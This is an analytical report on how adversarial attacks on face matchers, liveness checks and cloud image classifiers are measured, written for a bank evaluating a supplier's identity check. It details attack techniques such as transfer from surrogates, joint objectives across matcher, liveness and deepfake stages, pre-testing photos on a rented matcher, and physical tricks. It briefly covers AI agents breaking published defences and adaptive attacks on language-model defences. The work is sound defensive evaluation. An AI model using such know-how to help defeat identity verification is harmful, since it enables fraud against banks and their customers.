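In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) dropped most of these assumptions at once. They attacked four cloud services that analyse any picture a paying customer sends: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud) and Baidu Cloud. They combined nine attack algorithms with 20 surrogate models of varying design, size and training, and used each of the 180 combinations to alter the same 200 photos, which produced 36,000 adversarial examples. They did this once for recognising objects and once for classifying a face as male or female, which Google's service did not offer.

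Mao and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to a tenth of its full range, or about 25 steps out of 255, compared with the usual limit of 16. The changes left faint noise that people could sometimes see, so they describe the experiment as a stress test.

It was harder to tell whether an attack had worked on the deployed services than in a laboratory. The surrogate models sorted images into ten object categories, but each service used far more labels and could return several at once. AWS, for example, labelled an unaltered photo of a baseball "sports" with 91.7 per cent confidence, "sphere" with 86.7 per cent and "baseball" with 78.9 per cent. Anyone who read only the top label might count this as a mistake.

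Mao and colleagues looked through each service's answers to the unaltered photos and picked out by hand the labels they would accept for each category. They also ignored labels below a confidence cut-off. Write P for the service's answer, a set of pairs (l, s) in which l is a label and s its confidence. Write M for the accepted labels for category c, and σ for the cut-off. Then

c matches P if P contains a pair (l, s) with l in M and s > σ.

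Suppose a photo of a baseball is altered so that the surrogate classifies it as an owl. Mao and colleagues counted the photo as misclassified if the service's answer no longer matched "baseball", and as matched if the answer matched "owl". If the service returned both "baseball" and "owl", the photo would count only as matched. If it returned only "food", the photo would count only as misclassified.

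The average results on object photos, for the 162 combinations that used surrogates of the ResNet family, were:

| Service | Confidence cut-off | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 10% | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 50% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 10% | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Aliyun has the lowest rate in one column and nearly the highest in the other. The misclassification rate matters to someone who wants a service to overlook a forbidden object. The matching rate is closer to measuring impersonation, where the attacker needs the system to give one particular wrong answer.

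On the face task, the rates were mostly lower. AWS misclassified 2.8 per cent of altered photos of women as men, compared with 6.9 per cent for Baidu and 8.2 per cent for Aliyun. For altered photos of men misclassified as women, the rates were 3.6, 11.7 and 4.9 per cent respectively. This task is the study's closest to an age check, because both judge an attribute from a face rather than match the face to a particular person.

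These percentages can't be used to rank the services, and Mao and colleagues discourage readers from doing so. The confidence cut-offs differ between services because Baidu and Aliyun give low confidence to many of their labels. The percentages also depend on the hand-picked lists, since reasonable answers count as mistakes if a list is too short and real mistakes go unnoticed if it is too long. The denominator is every altered photo sent, so the rate can also include photos that the service would have got wrong without the alteration.

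An average over many combinations also understates what a competent attacker could do. It gives the expected result for someone who picks a surrogate and an algorithm at random, whom Mao and colleagues call inexperienced. In a smaller experiment, they used surrogates from another family, VGG, and fitted a statistical model to the results. Adding up the model's terms for the best surrogate and algorithm gives a misclassification rate of about 45 per cent on Google and 29 per cent on AWS. These are estimates, not direct counts, but a claim about the highest success rate of any attack has to account for figures like these rather than the averages of 23 and 7 per cent.

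In a side experiment, Mao and colleagues added random noise at the full budget to each photo, without calculating which way to change each pixel. They tried new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. Google misclassified 39.1 per cent of the noisy photos, Baidu 36.7, Aliyun 25.4 and AWS 16.5. On every service, the rate was well above the average for the nine algorithms. Mao and colleagues conclude that the total change across the photo predicts transfer better than the largest change to any one pixel, which most benchmarks use to state their budget.

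Part of this result may arise simply because the services are worse at recognising noisy photos, in which case the surrogate contributed little. A tester could check this by sending equally noisy photos that had not been selected to fool any model. Without this comparison, a benchmark may count errors that any noise would have caused as successes for the attack.

### What did not carry over from the laboratory

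Several laboratory findings did not hold on the commercial services. Earlier studies had reported that simpler surrogates produce attacks that transfer better. For object photos, Mao and colleagues found no clear difference between small and large ResNet surrogates, and in the VGG family a medium-sized network beat both smaller and larger ones. Another laboratory study had found that attacks computed on VGG networks transferred widely while most other attacks worked only within their own network family, but no family was consistently best on the services.

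Earlier work had also suggested making the surrogate as confident as possible in its wrong answer, measured by the gap between its two highest raw scores. On the services, this gap predicted success poorly, and the gap between the probabilities computed from those scores predicted it better. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label sometimes transferred, although one laboratory study had found that they almost never did. The odd laboratory finding that attacks changing the photo in a single step transfer better than attacks refining the change over many steps also held on the services. Mao and colleagues suggest that the refined attacks rely too much on details specific to the surrogate.

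They also tested the common belief that attacks transfer better when the surrogate resembles the target. Surrogates that started from a pretrained model were about 5 per cent more accurate, which should have made them more like the commercial models. On object photos, using them lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 percentage points but raised the matching rate by 2.0. If resemblance were a single quantity, both rates should have moved in the same direction. A supplier who says its matcher is safe because it is "too different" from public models therefore needs to specify the difference and show that it matters for impersonation.

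The choice of service alone explained about 64 per cent of the variation in misclassification rates on object photos. The algorithm explained another 24 per cent, and the training choices that Mao and colleagues varied added about 1 per cent. Some of the difference between services comes from their cut-offs and label lists, so 64 per cent probably overstates the role of the models themselves. The result still makes it hard to apply a laboratory figure to a bank, because the laboratory tested a different model from the one the bank uses.

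The study has clear limits as evidence about identity checks. The services it tested label pictures and do not decide whether to open an account. Attackers sent images to the model without going through a camera or liveness check, and there was no stored portrait to match. The tests covered ten object categories and used the services as they were in or before 2022. The providers may have replaced those models since, so the percentages are best read as historical results. The study's definition of success and its warning about laboratory findings are still useful.

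### Small trials in papers about new attacks

A paper that presents a new attack may report a large benchmark on public models and a short trial on a commercial service. The trial can be much weaker evidence than its place in the paper suggests.

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, altered photos so that a model would give a label the attacker had chosen. On four public networks that the attack had not used, it succeeded 92 to 94 per cent of the time. They then sent altered photos to Google Cloud Vision, apparently 100 for each of five chosen labels, since 20 photos could not give figures such as 37 and 61 per cent:

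| Chosen label | Labels accepted | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Grey owl | Owl, screech owl, great grey owl | 24% |
| Goose | Goose, geese | 37% |
| Bulldog | Dog, companion dog | 61% |
| Parachute | Parachute | 23% |
| Street sign | Signage, street sign | 47% |

The success rate dropped sharply on Google, even though the chosen label only had to appear among the ten labels returned, whereas on the public networks it had to come first. (The table's caption describes both as "Top-1".) The highest rate also goes with one of the loosest definitions. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and an unaltered photo of a beagle could earn the label "dog". Zhao, Chu and colleagues give no rate for the same photos before the attack, so it is unknown how many of the 61 successes the attack caused.

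Three years later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried their attack on Baidu's service with 60 photos and one surrogate. They counted an attack as successful under the easier definition if the service's top answer was wrong, and under the stricter one if all of its top five answers were wrong. The paper gives the rates in a bar chart and reports a lead of at least 5 per cent over competing attacks. If this means percentage points, a 5-point lead is three photos. Baidu's service can recognise more than 100,000 categories, so disagreement about which labels are acceptable for a few photos could erase that lead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reasonably describe the evidence as preliminary.

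Even a carefully scored trial of this size gives only a rough estimate of how often an attack would work. If an attack fools a service on 30 of 60 photos, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 38 to 62 per cent. Such a trial can still show that a service is not immune. Wu's tests on commercial cloud services are consistent with the drop on Google.

### Transfer between face matchers

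Face matching needs separate evidence because an attacker has to push a similarity score over a threshold rather than change a label. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which research teams submitted face matchers for attack. The organisers computed the attacks on ArcFace, a public face-matching model that was not among the entries. They ran 220,000 impersonation attempts with two algorithms on good-quality portraits similar to visa photos.

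| Entry | Equal error rate before the attack | Impersonation success, by algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.1% | 6.1% and 19.8% |
| Gradient Ascent-0 | 12.9% | 10.9% and 13.9% |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 13.1% | 11.2% and 14.1% |
| SaeidUCC | 39.2% | 47.1% and 46.8% |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a matcher accepts strangers as often as it rejects genuine users. At that threshold the last entry got about four in ten decisions wrong before anyone attacked it, so an attack success rate of 47 per cent mostly describes a matcher that barely worked. What Larkfield would want to know is

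effect of the attack = (altered photos accepted) − (the same photos accepted before alteration),

with both terms as shares of the same attempts at the same threshold. The contest's results don't allow this subtraction, because Tremoço and colleagues don't state the threshold at which they counted successes. It probably wasn't the equal-error threshold for the clean photos. One algorithm succeeded against Gradient Ascent-0 10.9 per cent of the time, but at that threshold 12.9 per cent of unaltered strangers would already have got in.

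None of these entries comes close to meeting NIST's limit on false matches. At such a strict threshold, an altered photo has to gain much more similarity, so attacks on a bank might succeed far less often. They could also succeed more often if the bank's supplier built its matcher on ArcFace or a very similar model, since the attacker would then have a near copy of the matcher.

The winning team blurred each photo slightly before analysing it, which probably helped to hold one algorithm to 6.1 per cent. But the organisers had not allowed for the blur when they computed their attacks, and an attacker who knew about it could.

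The contest also included attacks that try to stop a matcher from recognising someone. The most damaging were crude and needed no surrogate. Drawing a grid of black lines over the face succeeded 54 to 73 per cent of the time, and corrupting the pixel values succeeded 82 to nearly 100 per cent of the time. Such attacks achieve little at a locked door, because the person stays outside. But Larkfield's second claim depends on noticing when the same person applies under several names, so an attacker who avoids recognition there gets what they want. A human reviewer would notice a grid of black lines, though, which is a reason to test with changes that staff would plausibly overlook.

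### Why the figures mislead in both directions

A low transfer rate may only mean that the tester used a weak attack. Zhao, Chu and colleagues compare their method with one from 2018 on the same four public networks. The older attack produced the chosen label 1.6 to 3.4 per cent of the time, and theirs did so 92 to 94 per cent of the time. A tester with only the older method could have reported that these networks were nearly immune to such attacks, and the newer method would have made that report badly wrong even though the networks had not changed.

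An attacker can also try more than once. At Aliyun's rate of 6.4 per cent, ten different photos would give about a 48 per cent chance of at least one success, if the results are independent. An attempt limit does little to prevent this if the attacker can rent the same matcher, as Larkfield assumes. They can test photos there until one works, which takes about 16 tries on average, and then send only that photo to the bank, which sees a single attempt. The low transfer rate then adds only a little work for the attacker, provided that the rented matcher and the bank's behave alike.

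The attacker may also use the target's outputs to improve each attempt, or avoid adversarial examples, as the Murcia suspect did. Transfer rates don't measure how well either method works.

High rates can mislead just as badly. Suppose that 90 per cent of altered selfies fool a matcher when a tester submits them as files. If an attacker has to show them to a camera, perhaps a third still work after capture, and the liveness check might pass a tenth of those. The overall success rate would then be

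0.90 × 0.33 × 0.10 ≈ 0.03.

These figures are invented. A tester can't take the real ones from three separate studies, because each rate has to be measured on the images that survived the previous step. For example, the changes that survive a camera may be the coarse ones, which a liveness check might catch more easily. If an attacker injects images instead of presenting them to the camera, there is no loss at the camera and the calculation changes.

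A service may also look for altered images directly. In a separate part of the contest, the top-ranked detector missed 0.2 per cent of altered photos and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of clean ones. If a service ran such a detector before its matcher, even a weak matcher would be hard to attack by transfer, at least until attackers designed photos to fool the detector as well.

A high transfer rate should worry Larkfield most when the target was its supplier's current matcher at the bank's own threshold. That result would show that the bank depends on its other checks to stop altered photos, though it would not show that an attacker could open an account. With a different target, a benchmark mainly helps testers choose which attacks to try first.

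Suppose that the supplier tells Larkfield that "only 6 per cent of adversarial images transfer to our matcher". Before using the figure, the bank needs to know:

| What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which matcher and version was the target? | The same attacks misclassified 6.4% of object photos on one service and 23.2% on another in the test by Mao and colleagues |
| Did success mean any wrong answer, or a match with a chosen person? | On Baidu the rates for any wrong label and for the surrogate's wrong label were 19.3% and 2.9% |
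| What was the threshold, and how many unaltered photos passed at it? | Ordinary false matches may otherwise count as successful attacks, as they may have done in the contest that Tremoço and colleagues report |
| Which attacks did the testers use, and is the figure an average or the best result? | A newer attack raised success from about 3% to over 90% on the public networks that Zhao, Chu and colleagues used |
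| How large were the changes, and did the testers try plain noise of the same size? | Larger changes tend to transfer better, and some errors may have nothing to do with the surrogate |
| How many photos did they use, and how did they choose them? | In the Baidu trial by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 5 percentage points would be three photos |
| Did the photos go in as files, by injection or through a camera, and did the service process them as usual? | Capture, cropping and noise removal can weaken an attack |
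| How many attempts can an attacker make, and can they rent the same matcher? | An attacker can discard the failures before contacting the bank |
| Which other checks were running? | A figure for the matcher alone says nothing about forged documents, liveness checks or human review |

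## Testing a recognition model against an attacker who knows the defence

A transfer benchmark uses the same altered photos whatever defence the target has, but an attacker who knows the defence will compute new ones. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester acts as this attacker, learning how the defence works, designing an attack for it, and improving the attack until more effort stops helping. The method is the same for a face matcher, a liveness check and a deepfake detector, which looks for signs that software generated or altered a face. The tester usually has a copy of the model, so the result shows how one component, or a chain of them, performs in something close to the worst case.

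### How a weak test gives false comfort

In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a defence against their own attack, in which coloured light on a printed portrait could make a liveness check accept the print as a live person. They retrained the check on images in whichever colours confused it most. The retrained check misclassified 19 per cent of test images tinted with five randomly chosen colours. When they ran the attack again and let it search for colours that worked on the retrained check, the check accepted 85 per cent of fakes as live.

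The 19 per cent figure seems to cover genuine faces as well as fakes, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The retraining helped a little. Before it, the attack fooled the check every time, using about 24,000 queries on average, and afterwards it needed more than 33,000. But a buyer who saw only the 19 per cent figure would have badly overestimated the defence.

Later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke ten in 2017, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported circumventing seven of nine, though *AutoAdvExBench* puts the number at eight. Breaking a single defence is now so routine that researchers no longer treat it as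 a contribution, and they tend to publish flaws that defeat many at once. These counts show that peer review and the designers' own tests let many weak defences through, but they can't give the share of all defences that fail, because the attackers chose their targets.

Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences tested, whose original papers had given success rates near zero.

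### Gradient masking

Many of these defences failed because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the model's gradient useless to an attacker, but adversarial examples still fool the model. The "obfuscated gradients" described in the 2018 paper are largely the same problem.

Suppose a matcher reduces each selfie to one number, u, and accepts the selfie if u is at least 0.15. A stranger's selfie has u = 0.12, and the perturbation budget lets the attacker change u by up to 0.05. An attacker with white-box access calculates that raising u raises the score, so they raise u to 0.17 and the matcher accepts the selfie.

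The defender now rounds u to the nearest tenth before comparing it with the threshold. Values from 0.15 up become 0.2 or more and pass, while values just below become 0.1 and fail, so every decision is the same as before. But a tiny change to 0.12 no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and the white-box attack has no direction to follow. Its success rate falls from 100 per cent to zero. A tester who stopped here would report a perfect defence, even though an attacker guessing at random within the budget would get in 20 per cent of the time. To undo the masking, the tester calculates the direction without the rounding, then checks the resulting image with the rounding on.

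Real defences can hide the gradient less obviously, through compression, noise or a very steep scoring function, so testers look for signs of this. One sign is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack. An attacker who has the model can also run the black-box attack, so a white-box test that does worse is a poor test. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents an automated testing framework that includes this comparison in the checks it runs before the main attacks, with a gap of 0.15 as the threshold. Its experiments used ten models that classify small photos of objects.

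Testers can also remove the perturbation budget. The attacker can then replace their selfie with a good photo of the victim, so the success rate against a matcher should approach 100 per cent, with only the matcher's false non-matches keeping it lower. If it levels off at 60 per cent, the attack is failing to find images that certainly exist.

Giving the attack more steps should also raise its success rate, at least at first. If an attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time after ten steps and still 5 per cent after a thousand, it probably got stuck at the start. A rate that climbs to 40 per cent and then levels off is much less suspicious. A defence can pass all of these checks and still fail against a better attack.

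### An adaptive evaluation, step by step

Suppose Larkfield's supplier announces a new version of its face check that blurs each selfie slightly, crops it at random, and runs a deepfake detector before the matcher. The supplier says these changes have cut the success rate of attacks from 80 per cent to 4 per cent.

The tester starts by switching the new defences off and repeating the supplier's attack. If it now succeeds 30 per cent of the time instead of 80, the tester has a different version, a different threshold or a mistake in the code, and can't interpret the 4 per cent until they find out which. Reproducing a result can take a surprising amount of work. Carlini and colleagues tried to run the published code for defences in 211 papers, allowing a few hours for each, and got the code from 46 to work. Most failures came from outdated software and missing instructions, and they stress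 that a failure does not mean the paper was wrong.

Next, the tester writes down what each defence relies on, because each of these assumptions suggests an attack. The blur helps only if the attack depends on fine detail, and the random crop helps only if it depends on the exact position of pixels. The detector helps only if images that fool the matcher also look unusual to the detector.

An attack needs an objective, which is the quantity the attacker tries to increase. To test the blur, the tester should maximise the similarity score of the *blurred* photo, because this favours broad changes that survive blurring. Tremoço and colleagues did not do this for the blurring entry that won the 2025 face-recognition contest.

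All the stages have to go into the same objective. Write s for the similarity score, l for the liveness score and g for the deepfake detector's score, with higher values meaning "more genuine", and write τ with a subscript for each threshold. One suitable objective is the smallest margin:

J(x + d) = min(s − τₛ, l − τₗ, g − τ_g).

The altered image gets through every stage only if J is zero or more. An image that beats the matcher's threshold by 0.20 but misses the liveness threshold by 0.05 fails, while one that beats all three by 0.02 succeeds. An attack on the matcher alone would prefer the first image. (The scores need a common scale, or the stage with the largest numbers will dominate.)

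When the defence is random, the tester averages. In expectation over transformation, they look for the change that works best across many random versions of the image:

maximise E[J(t(x + d))] over d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where t is a random transformation, such as one of the supplier's crops, and E is the average over all of them. In practice, the tester draws k transformations and uses the mean of the k results. They then measure success on fresh draws, since a change may have been fitted to the ones used in the search.

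Randomness gives only limited protection because an attacker can average it out. Suppose that one version of a photo is truly better than another by 0.01, but random cropping adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. An attacker who compares one score from each version picks the better photo about 56 per cent of the time. If they average 100 scores for each, they pick it about 92 per cent of the time. This raises the number of queries per comparison from two to 200, which is a major obstacle for someone with three attempts at a bank but a minor one for someone with their own copy of the model.

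The tester then increases the number of steps, starting points and random draws, and plots the attack's success rate against each. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the last measured rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A claim about an attacker with 20 working days needs a test that comes reasonably close to that effort.

Finally, the tester counts the strongest attack for each photo. With n photos and several attacks,

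success rate = (number of photos on which at least one attack works) / n.

If two attacks each work on 60 of 200 photos, reporting only the better one gives a success rate of 30 per cent. But if they work on entirely different photos, the true rate is 60 per cent. Counting a photo as a success when either attack works assumes that the attacker can find out which one worked. They can do that on a rented matcher, even if the bank itself would block them after three attempts.

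### Why the stages belong in one attack

Cao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on joint objectives. Their target was a chain of three public models: a liveness check, a model that scores the quality of a face image, and a matcher. The attacker had a printed photo of the victim and wanted to get it past all three. They searched for a colour that minimised

E[1(rejected as fake) + λ(1 − Q) · 1(accepted as live)],

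where each indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, Q is the image quality between 0 and 1, and E averages over random changes in lighting, angle and sharpness. With λ = 0, the attack cares only about liveness. Larger values of λ penalise it for spoiling the image. On 50 photos, the results were:

| λ | Fooled the liveness check | Average quality | Got through the whole chain |
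|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.33 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.48 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0.56 | 94% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.58 | 95% |

A laboratory that tested only the liveness check would have found no difference between these four attacks. If it had run the liveness-only images through the whole chain, it would have reported a 29 per cent success rate and missed an attack that succeeds about three times as often. Testing every stage is therefore not enough if the attack was built for only one of them.

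The formula leaves out the matcher's similarity score because the print showed the victim's own face, which the matcher usually accepted once the quality was good enough. An attacker who started from their own face would have to include the score.

Cao and colleagues call the last column the overall success rate, but their definition can be read as counting only images that had already passed the liveness and quality checks. If so, the share of all attempts that got through would be lower, and the paper does not give the numbers needed to calculate it. The steep rise from 29 per cent would still be hard to explain unless the quality term made the images more usable.

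The researchers also adapted four published query attacks to the liveness check, in two versions each. Several fooled it every time, but their overall success rates ranged from 1 to 47 per cent because they left heavy distortions that degraded the image quality or disrupted the face match. The attacks were not designed to preserve the face, so these low rates are weak evidence of how well a redesigned version could perform.

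By the same reasoning, someone testing a deepfake detector should start with a face swap that the matcher already accepts, then alter it until the detector accepts it too, without losing the match. The detectors in the 2025 contest faced an easier test, because the organisers computed the alterations to fool a matcher and made no attempt to evade a detector. Even so, Tremoço and colleagues found that one team's detector did much worse on one type of alteration. It scored 0.989 overall at separating altered from clean photos, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 0.773 when the alteration was a grid of black lines, which was not in its training data.

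### In front of a camera

A physical adversarial example is an object, a pattern or a lighting effect that makes the model err when a camera photographs it.

In the simulations by Cao and colleagues, an attack that ignored variation in lighting and angle needed only 76 queries on average, but its images fooled the liveness check under just 53 per cent of random variations. Averaging over variations during the search raised this to 87 per cent but took more than 24,000 queries. The four older attacks failed completely when the search included the variations.

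They then printed portraits and photographed them with a phone. Without coloured light, 7 per cent of the prints fooled the liveness check. In the best arrangement of light and camera, 96 per cent did, and the overall rate was 88 per cent. With one colour that the search had found to work on many faces, the overall rate was 87 per cent when the camera faced the print but 42 per cent when it was off to one side.

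On two commercial liveness checks, the rates were far lower, at 10.6 and 3.2 per cent of 500 photos. The companies limited access, so Cao and colleagues chose colours and angles at random instead of searching for good ones. One system was also sensitive to the lighting and often refused the photo before it reached the liveness model. Because the attacker did not adapt, these figures can't show that the commercial checks are much stronger than the public one, though that may well be true.

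*Ghost Attack* takes a different approach. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used a reflection to lay a second person's face over the first in front of the camera, an old theatre trick. They did not optimise the image against any model. They recorded videos for 100 identities, took 8,482 frames from them, and ran the frames through five public matchers. For comparison, they made 100 digital morphs, images that blend two faces by software. At a false match rate of 5 per cent, the results were:

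| Matcher | Digital morphs accepted as someone else | Reflections accepted as someone else | Reflections accepted as the intended person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| AdaFace | 1.0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 10.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| VGG-Face | 37.0% | 26.7% | 6.1% |
| ArcFace | 21.5% | 32.8% | 6.7% |

AdaFace appears almost immune to digital morphs but accepts one in twelve reflections, while VGG-Face resists reflections better than morphs. A buyer who ranked these matchers by the digital test would get the wrong order for the physical one. The two attacks also blend faces differently, so the camera may not explain all of the difference in results.

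Most of the matches in ArcFace's headline figure are with a third person who was in neither picture, which doesn't help someone trying to open an account as a particular customer. At a stricter false match rate of 1 per cent, ArcFace accepted no reflections as the intended person, while buffalo_l still accepted 7.3 per cent. Buffalo_l accepted at least one frame in 27 of the 100 videos, which is the relevant figure if a service keeps trying frames until one passes. Even the stricter false match rate is 100 times the maximum NIST allows.

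Results changed even more for the morph detectors, which look for signs that a photo blends two people. At a setting meant to reject 3 per cent of genuine images, two of the four caught every digital morph but missed 20 and 51 per cent of the reflections. A third missed every digital morph and 61 per cent of the reflections.

The liveness results are much less convincing. Fitzsimmons and Czajka photographed portraits on a laptop screen and treated these as live faces, arguing that using volunteers instead would not have changed their conclusions. Three liveness models accepted 90 to 95 per cent of these portraits with no reflection. A working liveness check should have rejected them, because a photo on a screen is a presentation attack.

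| Liveness model | Accepted as live, no reflection | Accepted as live, strong reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.8% | 79.8% |
| DeepFace | 95.0% | 87.6% |

For two of the models, adding the reflection made the fake easier to catch. The right-hand column is better evidence that these three models could not recognise a laptop screen than that the attack evades liveness checks, the conclusion Fitzsimmons and Czajka draw. They also report separate rates for matching, liveness and morph detection, so the share of frames that got past all three is unknown, even though they present the attack as beating them simultaneously.

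### When designers attack their own defence

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, proposed a defence against query attacks and ran adaptive tests on it themselves. The defence alters the confidence scores the model returns, without changing the model itself or its top answer. The altered scores are meant to send attackers in the wrong direction when they compare the scores of two slightly different images. The defence adds about 15 per cent to the computing time.

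If θ is the angle between the direction an attacker estimates from the altered scores and the best direction, a small step in the estimated direction makes cos θ times as much progress as an equal step in the best one. In tests on ten ImageNet photos, the average angles ran from about 25 to 84 degrees, with many near 50. At 50 degrees, the attacker makes 64 per cent of the ideal progress per step. Other attackers try random changes and keep the ones that seem to help. Under the paper's theory, their chance of a wrong choice is roughly θ/180 when steps are very small, or 28 per cent at 50 degrees. The defence therefore seems likely to slow many attacks rather than stop them, which makes the query limit important.

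Javeri and colleagues set that limit at 1,000. On 1,000 ImageNet photos and a vision transformer, an ordinary query attack succeeded 97.9 per cent of the time without a defence. They compared their method with an earlier one from 2022, which gives the returned scores a wavy pattern so that the attacker gets caught in the dips:

| Attack | Earlier defence (2022) | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query attack | 26.7% | 33.8% |
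| The same, averaging ten answers per image | 21.9% | 24.0% |
| The same, reversing direction when progress stalls | 40.5% | 30.1% |

The earlier defence shows why testers need to know what a defence relies on. Averaging was useless against it because the pattern is fixed, so the same image always gets the same answer. Reversing direction helps the attacker climb out of a dip in the wavy pattern, and it raised success from 26.7 to 40.5 per cent. A tester who had tried only averaging would have concluded that the defence withstood adaptive attacks.

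Something similar may have happened with the new defence. It is not random, so averaging wastes nine queries out of ten, and it does not produce a regular wave. Both adaptive attacks did worse than the ordinary one, which suggests that neither suited the defence. The paper gives no details of how the adaptive attacks measured the size of a change. The table uses the largest change to any pixel value, the assumption that fits best, because averaging identical answers should not raise the success rate. Javeri and colleagues report 30.1 per cent as the worst adaptive case, but an attacker who knows the defence could also run the ordinary attack, so the worst case should be at least 33.8 per cent, and higher if different attacks work on different photos.

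An obvious next test is an attack that ignores the scores and uses only the top answer, which the defence leaves unchanged. Such attacks usually need more queries, and Javeri and colleagues concentrate on attacks that use scores because those are stronger against an undefended model. Against this defence, attacks that ignore the scores could be stronger. A tester should also raise the limit well beyond 1,000 queries. For Larkfield, the defence would matter mainly on the rented matcher, because it returns scores and the bank's own app does not. All of these experiments used photos of objects, so the defence's effect on a face matcher is unknown.

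### Automated and independent attempts

Designers have little reason to spend months trying to break their own product. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. They gave each agent a defence's code and the paper describing it, and asked for images that defeated the defence. The test set contained 51 implementations of real defences and 24 from a self-study course, which follow published ideas but have clean, simple code.

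One agent broke 75 per cent of the course exercises but only 13 per cent of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21 per cent of them and 54 per cent of the exercises. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in untidy research code. Giving an agent the paper in which human researchers had already broken the defence did not help much. The results date from March 2025, and newer models would probably do better, so a defence that survived these agents has passed only a modest test. Successful attacks also need checking by hand, because Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have run some defences in simplified form or with poor settings.

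Automated search for attacks has since become more capable in research on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining and tuning those methods. The paper argues that any new defence should have to withstand this kind of search. The same standard seems reasonable for face checks, and a supplier could run such a search on every new version at modest cost.

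Independent human tests are scarcer. The 2025 contest was independent of the teams that entered, and the best matcher still had an attack success rate of 30.8 per cent across all the attacks, but the attacks were not adaptive. The commercial trial by Cao and colleagues was also independent, but they could not tune the attack. Larkfield needs an independent, adaptive test of a complete commercial identity check, and neither study provides one. The bank will probably have to pay for its own, and the contract should give the testers access to the models or at least to unlimited scores.

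### What certified robustness guarantees

Since every attack test leaves open the possibility of a better attack, some researchers try to prove that none exists. A model has certified robustness at an image x, with radius r, if

f(x + d) = f(x) for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ r.

The guarantee covers all changes within the radius, including ones nobody has thought of, so adaptive attackers can't break it if the proof and the software are correct.

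Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a guarantee. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. For a check with two answers, such as live or fake, suppose that the more common answer appears with probability p, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. The certified radius is then

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It equals 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.33 when p is 0.99. The intuition is that a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one and the majority can't switch. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

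With σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A face crop of 160 by 160 pixels in three colours has 76,800 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the certificate covers about half a step per value on the 0-to-255 scale. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73, about three times the radius. More noise gives a larger radius but also makes the face harder for the matcher to recognise.

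Masks, glasses, reflections and coloured light change an image far more than this. A mask that covers a quarter of the crop and changes each value there by 0.2 has a size of about 28, nearly 50 times the certified radius. The wearer doesn't care whether the change is small, as long as the camera accepts it. Cao and colleagues used an online platform to survey 40 people who said they worked in industry. The group was small and self-selected, but 78 per cent thought attacks without a tight pixel limit were more harmful in practice. More usefully, the researchers also tested defences against coloured light. One defence, listed as "RS" and probably randomised smoothing, did well on ordinary images but misclassified 40 per cent of the coloured ones.

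A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If a liveness check accepts a mask, a certificate for that image proves that the check will still accept it after any small change. Larkfield could still use certification in the separate white-box test of its supplier's matcher, to rule out attacks that use the faintest pixel changes without searching for them. Certification would not have helped in Murcia, because a replaced video has no original picture for the fake to stay close to, and a certified matcher would have accepted the matching faces just as an ordinary one would.

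## Certification tests with fake faces and injected video

If Larkfield asks its supplier for evidence, the supplier will probably send certificates. A certificate costs the bank nothing and usually reports tests by an independent laboratory. But the laboratory can vouch only for the attacks it tried, and two "Level 2" certificates may cover quite different attacks. The bank needs to know what the laboratory did, how long it had, and what counted as a pass.

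### Fakes shown to the camera

Most liveness certificates cite the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. Its 2023 edition, *Biometric presentation attack detection*, describes how to test a liveness check and report the results. It covers only attacks at the capture device, which in a phone check means fakes shown to the camera. It does not cover injected video or the security of the system as a whole.

The standard groups fakes into types, called species. Masks made from the same material by the same process, for example, would be one type. The laboratory has to analyse each type separately and report an APCER for each.

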